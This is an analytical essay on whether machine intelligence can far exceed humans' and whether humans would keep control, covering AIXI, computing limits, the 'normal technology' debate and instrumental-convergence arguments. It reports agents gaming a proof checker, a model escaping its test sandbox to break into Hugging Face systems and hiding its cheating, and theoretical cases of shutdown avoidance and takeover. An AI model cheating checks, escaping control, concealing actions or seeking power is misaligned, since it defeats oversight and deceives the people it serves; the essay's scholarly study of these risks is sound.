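Here π is the agent, a rule that chooses an action based on everything it has observed so far. An environment μ is a rule that returns an observation and a reward after each action. E is the set of all environments that a computer could run and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces μ on a chosen reference computer. Υ averages the agent's performance over all environments in E and gives simpler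 ones more weight. Each extra bit of program length halves the weight, so an environment with a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit program.

One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, an agent does best by guessing one head every time, which wins half the rounds. If they are biased, an agent that notices can do better by switching to zero or two. Their measure, Υ, adds up performance over this game and infinitely many others, so an agent has to learn quickly in many different games to score well.

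AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier, is the agent with the highest possible score. It starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and gives simpler environments higher probability. After each observation it updates the probabilities by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs from evidence. It then takes the action with the highest expected future reward across all the hypotheses. No agent has a higher weighted average across the environments, though another may do better than AIXI in a particular one.

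Nobody can build AIXI. It would have to work out what every possible program outputs, including programs that run forever without producing anything, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which programs will finish. Researchers have written programs that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power. But Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, say the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which is not enough on its own to build a modern engine.

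The existence of a maximum proves little about how far real machines can go, because AIXI can far outperform humans at a task where no real machine could. Suppose an agent is rewarded for predicting the next digit in a stream that a good cipher produces from a secret 1,000-bit key. The program behind the stream is short, so AIXI would make at most some thousands of mistakes and then predict almost perfectly. A human would never do better than chance. Neither would any physical machine if the cipher has no weakness, because there are about 10³⁰¹ keys to try and only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

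Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the choice of reference computer can change the scores almost completely. One can design a reference computer for which by far the most likely hypothesis is that any departure from a certain routine means zero reward forever. AIXI then keeps to the routine, however silly, unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. Judged by the original computer, this AIXI can score close to the minimum, and with a suitably chosen computer any program can score close to the maximum. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that the score depends almost entirely on environments whose programs are 100 bits or shorter, although nearly all environments have longer ones. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's use of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler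 hypotheses, to justify the weights.

For these reasons, researchers cannot use Υ to determine how far humans are from the maximum, and nobody has computed it for a human. The measure does support the modest claim that nothing in a general definition of intelligence makes the human level a natural stopping point.

### What digital minds can do that brains cannot

A more practical argument starts from the differences between computers and brains. Genewein and colleagues list advantages of digital intelligence that grow as computers improve. The most obvious is speed. Current language models can take in several books in seconds, and more computing power lets a system think faster or pursue many lines of thought at once. A system's working memory can also be far larger than a person's, and today's models have memorised large parts of the internet.

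Copying may matter more than either. A hospital that wants ten more surgeons as good as its best one has to train each of them for about a decade, and not all of them will turn out as well. A developer with one good program can have ten copies within minutes, each with everything the original has learned. The developer can also pause a copy or restore it from a backup, and can move it to a newer, faster machine, which nobody can do with a human mind.

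Digital systems can also share experience directly. If a thousand copies of a model each spend a day on different tasks, developers can train the next version on all thousand records. Copies with the same design can also pool the adjustments to their weights. People have to put what they learned into words, and much of it gets lost. However, Genewein and colleagues note that a recording of someone else's decisions may not contain enough information to teach a system how to decide.

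Brains have some advantages too. Analogue computation, which uses continuously varying physical quantities instead of digits, could in principle use less energy. The computer scientist Neil Lawrence argues that slow communication has helped people think, because it forces them to form compact ideas about the world and each other. Machines without this bottleneck may never need to form such ideas. They can get many of them from training on human writing, but it is unclear whether that is enough.

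None of the advantages on the list requires a better algorithm than the brain's. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did with hundreds of geniuses in about five years. It would be odd to call such a being human-level, even if each of its thoughts were no better than a human's. Genewein and colleagues also think AI is unlikely to plateau near human intelligence, at least if large groups of AI systems count. They are less sure how well such groups would work. Human organisations benefit from having members who know different things, while a million copies of one model may share blind spots, and adding more copies would not help with a problem that none of them can begin to solve.

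### Room for computation

Physics sets a minimum energy cost for computing, and comparing it with the brain's energy use gives some idea of how much room is left. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second. A computer with the same power supply could therefore erase up to 20 ÷ (2.9 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

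Estimates of the brain's computing power vary enormously. The roboticist Hans Moravec put it at about 10¹⁴ operations a second. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, thought 10¹⁵ would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. In a 2008 study of brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that simulating the brain would take 10¹⁸ operations a second if neurons are modelled as simple spiking units, and 10²² if the model includes their detailed electrical behaviour.

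An operation in these estimates is usually arithmetic on numbers many bits long, and an ordinary chip might erase about a thousand bits to do one. If so, the Landauer limit allows 7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second for 20 watts. That is 70,000 times Moravec's estimate, 7,000 times Carlsmith's and only 7 times the lower one from Sandberg and Bostrom. Their higher estimate exceeds the limit, so the brain cannot be doing that many conventional operations. It is the number a digital computer would need to imitate biological detail, much of which may contribute nothing to thought.

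Machines could do far more computing than brains even if brains are nearly as efficient as physics allows, because a machine can use more than 20 watts and be larger than a skull. Nvidia's H100, a chip that went on sale in 2022, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and draws 700 watts. By Carlsmith's estimate, it does as much computing as a brain, though it uses 35 times the power. A data centre with 100 megawatts for its chips could run more than 140,000 of them.

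But far more computing does not guarantee far more intelligence. If a program solves a puzzle by trying every combination of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the work, so 7,000 times as much computing lets it handle only about 13 more choices. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about chess, in which strong programs search only a tiny part of the possible games and rely on good judgement about which moves deserve attention. Extra computing may add a great deal of ability with better methods but almost none with poor ones, and we cannot work out from the Landauer limit which methods exist.

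### Limits that bind any intelligence

A superintelligence would still face limits. Genewein and colleagues list six kinds, some of which come from physics. Besides Landauer's minimum, there are upper bounds on how fast a given amount of matter can compute and how much information fits into a given space. Light travels only about 10 centimetres during one tick of a 3-gigahertz processor, and no signal can travel faster, so a very large mind could not react very quickly as a whole.

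Other limits concern the world outside the computer. Experiments that nobody can simulate accurately have to run in real time, so a trial of whether patients survive for five years takes five years. Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter may be impossible to make. Measurements are never perfectly precise, which limits how well anyone can predict or control a system such as the weather.

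The remaining limits are mathematical. Some problems require more steps than any computer could carry out, and Gödel's and Turing's theorems show that no formal method can answer certain questions. These limits restrict machines much less than they seem to. Playing provably perfect chess would require searching an impossibly large number of games, but a program can beat every human without doing so. Genewein and colleagues concede that we can therefore infer little from their list of limits about whether a superintelligence could, for instance, cure ageing. Every limit on the list also applies to humans, so the list doesn't settle how far machines could surpass us.

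Ord separates six ceilings at which AI might level off, from the most distant to the nearest:

- Even a perfect reasoner would not know everything or win every game. It would still have to do experiments, and chaotic systems would still surprise it.
- Resources are finite. The solar system has one star out of about 200 billion in the galaxy, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- The best possible silicon chip may be far worse than the best possible computer.
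- The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than some other program using the same computing power.
- Training data may lack what a system needs to learn, especially knowledge that people never write down.
- Progress may stop earlier still, because of some flaw in the system that began it.

Ord points out that self-improvement in machines could end well before the first of these, which people often assume it would reach, and that two such processes could end at different levels. This weakens arguments that treat a superintelligence as practically omniscient. It gives little support to the view that AI will stop at the human level, because none of the six has any obvious connection with how clever humans are, except perhaps the shortage of data, since so much of the data comes from humans.

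### Where progress could stall sooner

Data is also the first bottleneck Genewein and colleagues discuss. Developers may run out of good new text later this decade, and models that train repeatedly on their own unfiltered output can get worse. Developers can counter this by filtering the output, or by generating data with a process that is better than the model itself. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, learned chess and Go by playing against itself. It searched ahead to find better moves than its network would choose alone, then trained the network to choose those moves. This works well where the rules determine who won. It is harder to apply to tasks like diplomacy, so a shortage of data may limit some abilities much more than others.

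Resources are a more certain obstacle if developers rely on spending. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing per dollar grows 1.5-fold, investment grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Together, these increase "effective compute", which counts gains in efficiency as if they were extra hardware, about tenfold a year. Investment cannot keep growing at that rate, because spending of $100 billion a year would reach about $950 trillion after a decade, roughly eight times the output of today's world economy. But AI may earn enough to pay for some of the growth, while efficiency continues to improve even without it. They cautiously estimate that the cost of computing for a fixed job falls to a quarter each year, so a job costing $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years, though cheaper computing would not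 guarantee new abilities.

The "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis of Alexander Lerchner, one of the DeepMind team, holds that systems trained on human ideas can recombine them but cannot form fundamentally new ones. Genewein and colleagues think it very unlikely that a current model trained on an equally large quantity of text, but containing only science from before Newton, would arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the concept of universal gravitation. But no single person from 1600 would have got there by reading either. It took many people three centuries, with telescopes and experiments, and a fair test would give the machine the same help. Genewein and colleagues offer similar counters to the hypothesis. Systems could learn by acting in the world, or large groups of them could achieve what one cannot. If new concepts do have to come from experiments, progress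 could continue, but no faster than the experiments.

Evaluation may be harder to fix. Training requires telling better answers from worse ones, and people may no longer be able to do that above the human level. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and many others copied the trick. Some agents reported the cheating and eventually organised a boycott. The proposed remedies are to have AI write and run new tests, to use AI systems as monitors, and to set open-ended goals such as scientific discovery, where success is real but slow to measure. Repairing the checker may be enough in mathematics, but nobody has a checker for a 30-year economic policy. Machines could therefore become far better than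 humans at proving theorems long before anyone knew how to train them to be far better at governing.

Three more bottlenecks complete the list. Large neural networks may turn out to be the wrong approach, in which case somebody would have to find a better one. Research may also get harder as the easy discoveries run out. Keeping up the historical improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI systems could do that work, developers could add 18 times as many of them in weeks, though the experiments would still take time. (Whether AI speeds up its own development is a question for evidence about current laboratories.)

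The last bottleneck is a deliberate slowdown, through regulation or after a serious accident, though commercial and military rivalry would work against this. In 2010 Chalmers called this kind of obstacle a motivational defeater. He thought a decision not to build superintelligence was more likely to prevent it than any limit on intelligence itself.

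## The case that able machines will remain ordinary tools under human control

Even if machines can far surpass human intelligence, humans may remain in charge of them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades while people and organisations stayed in control. A "normal" technology in their sense can still have major effects, and they expect AI to become far more capable than it is today. They predict that people can keep AI under control and recommend making the effort to do so. They leave out military AI, which is a serious gap because armies may have the strongest reasons to let fast machines make decisions.

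### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor think power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, matters more than intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. On this view, the worry about AI is that more capable systems will gain more power and humans will then lose control of them. People who fear superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can stop capable systems from gaining power, so they try to ensure that a powerful system would have good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor want to prevent that gain in power by limiting what AI systems can do in the world, however capable they become.

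The distinction also affects whom to compare with machines. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI could be more intelligent, in any useful sense, than people working with AI. Genewein and colleagues instead define superintelligence by comparison with experts limited to the technology of 2010. That fixed standard is better for measuring machines' progress, but to judge who will be in charge, it is better to compare machines with the people living at the time, using whatever tools they have.

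Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that chess shows the weakness of this comparison. A grandmaster paired with a strong program can hardly do better than play the program's moves, so the human adds almost nothing. If most work became like this, people with AI would still perform as well as AI alone, but employers would have good reason to drop the people. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that few real tasks are like chess, because speed rarely decides the result. Where it does, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers automate the parts that need speed and people keep control of the whole.

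### Forecasting, persuasion and missing data

Narayanan and Kapoor make two testable predictions. They expect that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that much of the error in forecasting cannot be removed, because elections depend partly on chance and good forecasters already get nearly everything they can from the available evidence.

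Scott Alexander disagrees in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. He is part of the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and soon becomes superintelligent. Alexander argues that evolution never selected people for accurate forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they never meant people working without aids. Better polls, better training and advances in AI all improve human forecasts. That is fair, but a human team that could use the best AI available could copy its forecast and never lose. The prediction is only worth testing if the team's tools stay simple, as the original wording suggests.

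The prediction about persuasion is narrower than it looks. Fraudsters rarely persuade anyone to act knowingly against their own interests. They convince people that a bad investment is a good one, and a machine could do the same. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly complain that many experiments ask people for little or nothing, such as agreeing with a claim or giving a £20 bonus to charity. But experiments can measure how well AI does at both kinds of persuasion, and the results should count for more than arguments about what is possible in principle.

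The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski describe a kind of error that more computation cannot remove. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, they consider what a decision-maker can learn when some of the data are missing. In July 2025 only 67.1% of households responded to the main US employment survey. Suppose that 60% of the people who answer such a survey have jobs, and let q be the unknown share with jobs among the people who do not answer. The share in the whole population is then

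0.671 × 0.60 + 0.329 × q ≈ 0.403 + 0.329q

Without any assumption about the people who did not answer, q could be anything from 0 to 1, so the true share lies between 40.3% and 73.2%. Economists call this partial identification, because the data only narrow the answer to a range. Surveying a million more people at the same response rate would leave the range just as wide. Assuming that q is within 10 percentage points of 60% shrinks the range to between 56.7% and 63.3%. Assuming that the people who did not answer are just like those who did gives exactly 60%. Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" holds that stronger assumptions make a conclusion less believable, and greater intelligence does not change that trade-off.

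The problem is much worse for election polls. Recent US polls commonly get responses from fewer than 2% of the people they contact. If 2% respond and split evenly between two candidates, then from the data alone, either candidate could have anywhere from 1% to 99% of the vote. Medicine has a similar problem, because nobody can observe how a patient given one drug would have done on another.

Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current kinds of machine learning will handle these problems better than humans do. Their mathematics shows that a better answer needs either a different type of data or a believable assumption. It does not rule out machines doing better, since they might be better than humans at finding both. Pollsters, for example, can compare past polls with election results to learn how people who did not respond tend to differ from those who did. A system that compared thousands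 of polls in dozens of countries might learn more than any human team. Missing data limit how good anyone's forecasts can be, but that limit keeps machines from beating humans only if humans are already close to it.

### From invention to adaptation

Even a machine with superhuman abilities has no effect on the world until somebody uses it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore distinguish between the invention of an AI method, the development of products that use it, and the spread of those products. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference keynote, Narayanan divides the spread into early adoption, when people try the tools, and adaptation, when organisations rearrange their work around them. He thinks adaptation takes decades and has hardly begun, even in software engineering.

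His model is the electrification of factories. Owners who replaced a steam engine with electric power and changed nothing else gained little. The large gains came some 40 years after Thomas Edison's first central power station, once factories had reorganised their floors around the assembly line. The reorganisation required different ways of training and hiring workers.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. Epic, a medical software company, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it could partly rely on diagnoses doctors had already made. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because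 each round of practice on real roads had to be safe.

Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work. The rest was deciding what to build, then testing, installing and maintaining the software and taking responsibility for its faults. If AI did the coding ten times faster and left the rest unchanged, a 30-hour job would take 21 hours, and even instant coding would cut it only to 20. So faster coding need not mean far fewer engineers, but only as long as AI cannot do the other two-thirds of the job.

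The two camps also disagree about how fast AI is spreading now, including in fields where mistakes are dangerous, such as medicine. A majority of doctors in an American Medical Association survey said they used AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this includes transcribing dictated notes, and that the share asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose only from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024. Those figures are two years old, but what people do with a tool is surely a better measure of adoption than how many have tried it.

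A deeper objection is that past inventions could not help with their own adoption. An electric motor could not redesign the factory, but a sufficiently able AI could plan the reorganisation and write the software for it. Narayanan doubts that AI agents will be "drop-in replacements" for workers, much as electric power was not a drop-in replacement for steam. He is probably right about today's systems, but the comparison is less convincing for a system that could learn a job as a new employee does.

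### Control without trust

Slow adoption helps people keep control of AI because organisations can test a system before they trust it. In one thought experiment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible takes over the world's resources to do it. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system that much power. They argue that if a robot broke traffic laws or stole when sent to fetch paperclips quickly, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with a factory.

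A more intelligent system might behave well in tests but badly once it had power. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, since developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to look for lies. They think that controlling AI without first giving it the right aims "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They prefer methods from computer security and safety engineering, such as giving each system access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, and stopping it automatically when it passes a set limit. An accounting agent, for example, might prepare payments but have no authority to send large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect a person to approve every action, because reviewers would start approving everything or competitors would skip the review.

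The *AI 2027* team expects these controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman. Competition might also push companies to remove the controls before any machine defeats them, since an agent with fewer restrictions gets more done. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that among self-driving car companies, the cautious one, Waymo, pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. But they concede that the market did not punish social media companies in the same way, because it is much harder to trace a harm to a news feed than a crash to a car. Many agents will do work whose harms are just as hard to trace, so self-driving cars may be a poor guide to them.

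They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research might settle the matter. They use the same term for the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements resolved the question. Alexander objects to giving such risks low priority, and the example seems to support him, because a 2% chance of an impact was a good reason to pay attention before the measurements came in.

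### Countermeasures

Yann LeCun expects people to keep control for a different reason. In the interview that Koçak and colleagues analysed, he argues that breakthroughs spread quickly through the technology industry, so no developer will gain a lasting, decisive advantage. He adds that people have always developed countermeasures to new technologies. An AI system that tried to manipulate someone would first have to get past that person's own AI assistant, which would be at least as intelligent and would work like a spam filter.

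LeCun expects AI methods to spread fast between laboratories, which may copy one another within months. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow spread into everyday use, since a hospital takes years to use a new method well. If both views are right, attackers could benefit before defenders, because a criminal does not need to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator. The journalist Derek Thompson calls Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay one of the wisest pieces on AI and accepts its account of jobs, but he does not share its optimism about risks.

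Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), that slow adoption of AI need not hold back attackers. They say the danger from misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more. They note that software for finding security flaws automatically was already superhuman and freely available years ago, and that it became a core tool for defenders, who know their own systems best. They still expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk. AI may write a fix for a security flaw in minutes, but a hospital remains exposed until somebody installs it.

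Roman Yampolskiy objects that existential risks allow no second chance. A spam filter can safely miss a few messages, because people recover from them and the filter improves. LeCun's history of countermeasures can include only threats that people survived long enough to answer.

### Does a machine need goals of its own?

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches a course on the social impact of AI at Stanford, restates the case for general readers in a 2026 Persuasion essay, *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. He argues that computers have no goals beyond those people give them, so a superintelligent one would wait for instructions. He also expects self-improvement to level off, much as a programmer might cut a browser's page-loading time from ten seconds to one and then to a tenth, but could never make a page load before the user asks for it. That limit is real, but the browser still ends up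 a hundred times faster, and a limit on machine intelligence could likewise be far above the human level.

Kaplan's main evidence is an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had disabled the usual safeguards and told the model to attempt advanced attacks, and the model broke in to cheat on the test. Kaplan observes that after escaping, the model pursued no aims of its own, finished its task and "dutifully reported its results".

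Two writers in the Breakthrough Journal, who usually write about environmental risk and disclaim special knowledge of AI, also see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. But in their account the agents disobeyed instructions, communicated secretly and covered up their cheating, because training had rewarded undetected cheating. This behavior is hard to reconcile with Kaplan's picture of an obedient machine. It also shows that a system can escape control without any wish to be free, by using forbidden means to pursue a goal people gave it. Kaplan would call this a bug, but such a bug could still be disastrous in a system with real power.

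The Breakthrough writers stress that every well-known incident has involved models being tested. They compare these tests to test flights, which push a prototype to extremes to find out how it fails. The test in this case did reveal flaws, which both companies then fixed. But it also counts somewhat against the view that control is easy, because the barriers around a test environment are the sort of external limit that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on, and they failed at a company with far more expertise than most of its customers.

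The same writers think that the real danger is how people will use AI, and that extinction is the wrong standard for judging that danger. They cite a 2025 RAND Corporation study that ruled out extinction by nuclear war only because there are too few warheads, though such a war might kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people.

### What both camps accept

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published by the two camps in November 2025, lists 11 points of agreement. Both camps accept that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything humans can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agree that strong AGI would not be normal at all if it arrived within the next decade, and that it will probably not arrive before 2029, though the three members of the *AI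 2027* team gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035.

Both camps also agree that nobody has solved misalignment, and that current systems should not control critical infrastructure or government decisions on their own. They say that developers should have to disclose their safety measures and that outside auditors should test their models. They think a rapid improvement in AI that a company kept secret would be dangerous.

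Narayanan and Kapoor claim that developers cannot produce machines in a laboratory that outdo humans at everything, because such machines would have to learn from long experience in the real world, at the world's pace. They do not claim that humans would easily control a workforce of such machines. They accept that their view will have failed if strong AGI comes within the decade. The case for continued human control therefore depends largely on a forecast about how machines will become capable, and it offers much less reassurance if that forecast is wrong.

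### How the expectations fared in 2026

The economy has so far behaved much as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Thompson found in May 2026 that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment was rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Reliability has also lagged behind ability. Narayanan's team tested models released by three leading companies over about two years, and he reports that accuracy rose dramatically while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent that always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks is useful, because its owner can give it only those tasks. One that fails unpredictably 30% of the time on every task has the same average accuracy but needs constant checking.

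Other expectations look weaker. Kapoor and colleagues wrote that before strong AGI, AI would not operate autonomously for long periods, but by late 2026 agents often completed software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Both camps expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, and in July 2026 Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to the "Eureka moments" of great scientists. AI systems have since helped to settle some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Narayanan had allowed for exceptions in narrow fields, and computers can check answers in mathematics, so his broader doubt about creativity could still be right. But these exceptions are much larger than he seemed to have in mind.

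Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. But they doubt this would lead to superintelligence, because many of the obstacles are outside the laboratory. A new drug, for example, still needs clinical trials, and its development often takes 10 to 15 years. That is a good reason to expect slow progress in medicine, but it does not apply to a machine that breaks into computers.

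## The case that more intelligent machines would take control from humans

People who expect humans to stay in charge of very able machines rely mainly on limiting what the machines can do. Their opponents doubt that such limits would hold against a machine far more able than the people who set them. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the worry with gorillas. Gorillas are much stronger than humans, but their survival now depends on human decisions because humans are more intelligent. Few people wish gorillas harm, but people clear forests for the timber and the land. Humans do have an advantage over machines that gorillas never had over humans, because they build the machines and can try to choose the machines' goals.

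Machines could take control suddenly if one with the wrong aims seized power. They could also gain control gradually as people became less necessary, without any machine trying to take over.

### From aims to takeover

The argument for a sudden takeover starts from the claim that intelligence and aims are independent, which Bostrom called the orthogonality thesis. Intelligence here means skill at finding means to an end, so a highly intelligent machine could have no aim except making paperclips. Some critics reply that a being that was intelligent enough would come to see what is right. Perhaps it would, but it might not care, just as a con artist can understand exactly how the victims will feel and cheat them anyway. The thesis is only that an intelligent machine with terrible aims is possible. It does not establish how likely one is, since developers do not pick aims at random.

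The next step in the argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that some means are useful for almost any end. Steve Omohundro and Bostrom developed it in papers published in 2008 and 2012. Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't do so if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own existence. Money, energy and computing power also help with most aims. A machine also has a reason to stop people from changing its aims. If a machine that aims to make paperclips were given a different aim, for example, it would make fewer of them. This step fails if the machine has stronger reasons not to act this way.

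The argument also depends on developers failing to give machines the right aims. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argue that developers will fail if they use anything like current methods, because training rewards behaviour and nobody specifies the aims that result. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced creatures that invented contraception and calorie-free sweeteners. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), describes a small example in software. A system was meant to stack a red brick on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red brick's top, so it learned to stand the red brick on end instead. But such systems are very simple, and stacking a brick wrongly is very different from trying to rule the world.

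Finally, the argument requires that the machine would win a conflict with humans. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that anyone can predict that a top chess program will beat an amateur, without being able to predict its moves. That is true when both players start with the same pieces. An amateur who starts with enough extra pieces will beat any program, and humans would start with the factories, the armies and the power switch. Nobody can yet measure how far superior intelligence would offset such an advantage. Even a machine that won might leave people alone if it cared about them slightly, since sparing them could take very little of its resources.

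### Thorstad's critique

Thorstad argues that even if power would be useful to a machine, it doesn't follow that the machine would take it. In his statement of instrumental convergence, Bostrom says that certain things would help an agent achieve a wide range of aims, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Thorstad replies that money would help with many of his own aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The argument for takeover also requires that machines be likely to pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses its own, a claim Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. An agent can pursue useful things without going that far, just as most people want to be paid but hardly any seek to rule the world.

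One defence of this strong claim appeals to misalignment. Thorstad agrees that some misalignment is likely, but points out that it can be harmless, as in a system that slightly overvalues people's drinking green tea. A dangerous system would have to give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humans, or value something else so much that it outweighed that harm. Russell imagines a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to speed up the trials. Thorstad thinks this might happen if developers had to write aims as crude formulas, but that language models understand instructions much better. He put Russell's case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it rejected the plan on the grounds that it would cause needless harm. He also expects systems to misapply their aims less often as they train in more varied settings.

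The GPT-4o test is weak evidence because it shows that the model could say what was wrong with the plan, but the worry is about what a system does when a forbidden step would help it finish a job.

The other defence is a 2021 proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in a certain model, most possible reward functions favour keeping options open. Suppose an agent must settle permanently in one of four states, one of which is being shut down, and the states carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in only six of the 24 possible orders. Roughly, the general theorem is that if one choice leads to a copy of everything another choice offers, and perhaps more, then at least as many rearrangements of the rewards favour the first choice as the second.

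Thorstad has three objections to using this result to predict a takeover. The theorem is about avoiding shutdown, which an agent might do without any plan to disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at everyone else's expense. "Power" in their model means being well placed to achieve one's aims, so even an agent devoted to saving whales would seek it.

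In the second objection, developers replace the single shutdown state with what Thorstad calls Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, which the agent can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the world in the model, so the theorem now implies that the agent will tend to go there. If the theorem predicts what real machines do, developers can make them safe by adding a Dreamland. But if a real machine would treat Dreamland as much the same as being shut down, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

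Thorstad's third objection seems the most damaging. Rearranging an agent's values does not tell us how easily it could have had different ones. He values helping an old woman across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but he was never as likely to rob her as to help her, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her would not make him more dangerous. Similarly, training does not give machines random aims. These objections do not show that superintelligent machines would be safe, and Thorstad does not claim that they do. He concludes that the argument is too weak to support the attention governments have given it.

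### The best reply

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, answers an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. He assumes that an agent maximises expected utility and that we know nothing about which outcomes it prefers. If one option lets the agent do everything another does and more, an agent with randomly drawn preferences is at least as likely to choose the first option as the second. This result applies to survival and free information, and roughly to resources.

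But Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what such an agent will choose. An agent facing four possible outcomes, A to D, might have two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to a half and leaves the others at a sixth each. An agent happy with anything except A will take the first option, which rules A out. An agent that wants only A will take the second, which gives A a chance of one in two instead of one in three. Which option gives more power therefore depends on what the agent wants.

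The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent of this kind can do better than having absolute power, and a near-certain ability to bring about nearly any outcome is almost as attractive. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict little in a world like today's, where nobody comes close to such power and pursuing it is risky.

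Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, reaches a similar view by comparing an AI's best way of seizing power with its best permitted option. In symbols, seizing power is rational for the machine if

p × S + (1 − p) × F − c > N

where p is its chance of success, S and F are the values it places on success and failure, c is how much it objects to what it must do along the way, and N is the value of the permitted option. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and suppose that the machine has no scruples, so that c is 0. A machine fairly content with its lot, with N at 0.9, would need a better than 90% chance of success. One with N at 0.2 would need only 20%. If the machine could take over easily by many different routes, p would be close to 1, and it could choose a route it did not object to. It would then seize power even if it only slightly preferred the result.

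This is the best reply to Thorstad, but it does not fully answer his point about the bank. Someone who cares about the victims of a robbery may object to the result as well as the method. Likewise, a machine that objected to humanity losing power would place little value on taking it, and so would not try even if it were easy. Tarsney argues that if we know nothing about a machine's aims, an aversion to power is no more likely than an attraction to it. Thorstad can reply that we do know something, because developers train machines to care about people. The dispute therefore depends on how reliable that training is, and Tarsney is undecided about how hard it will be to get right. But he says that even a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

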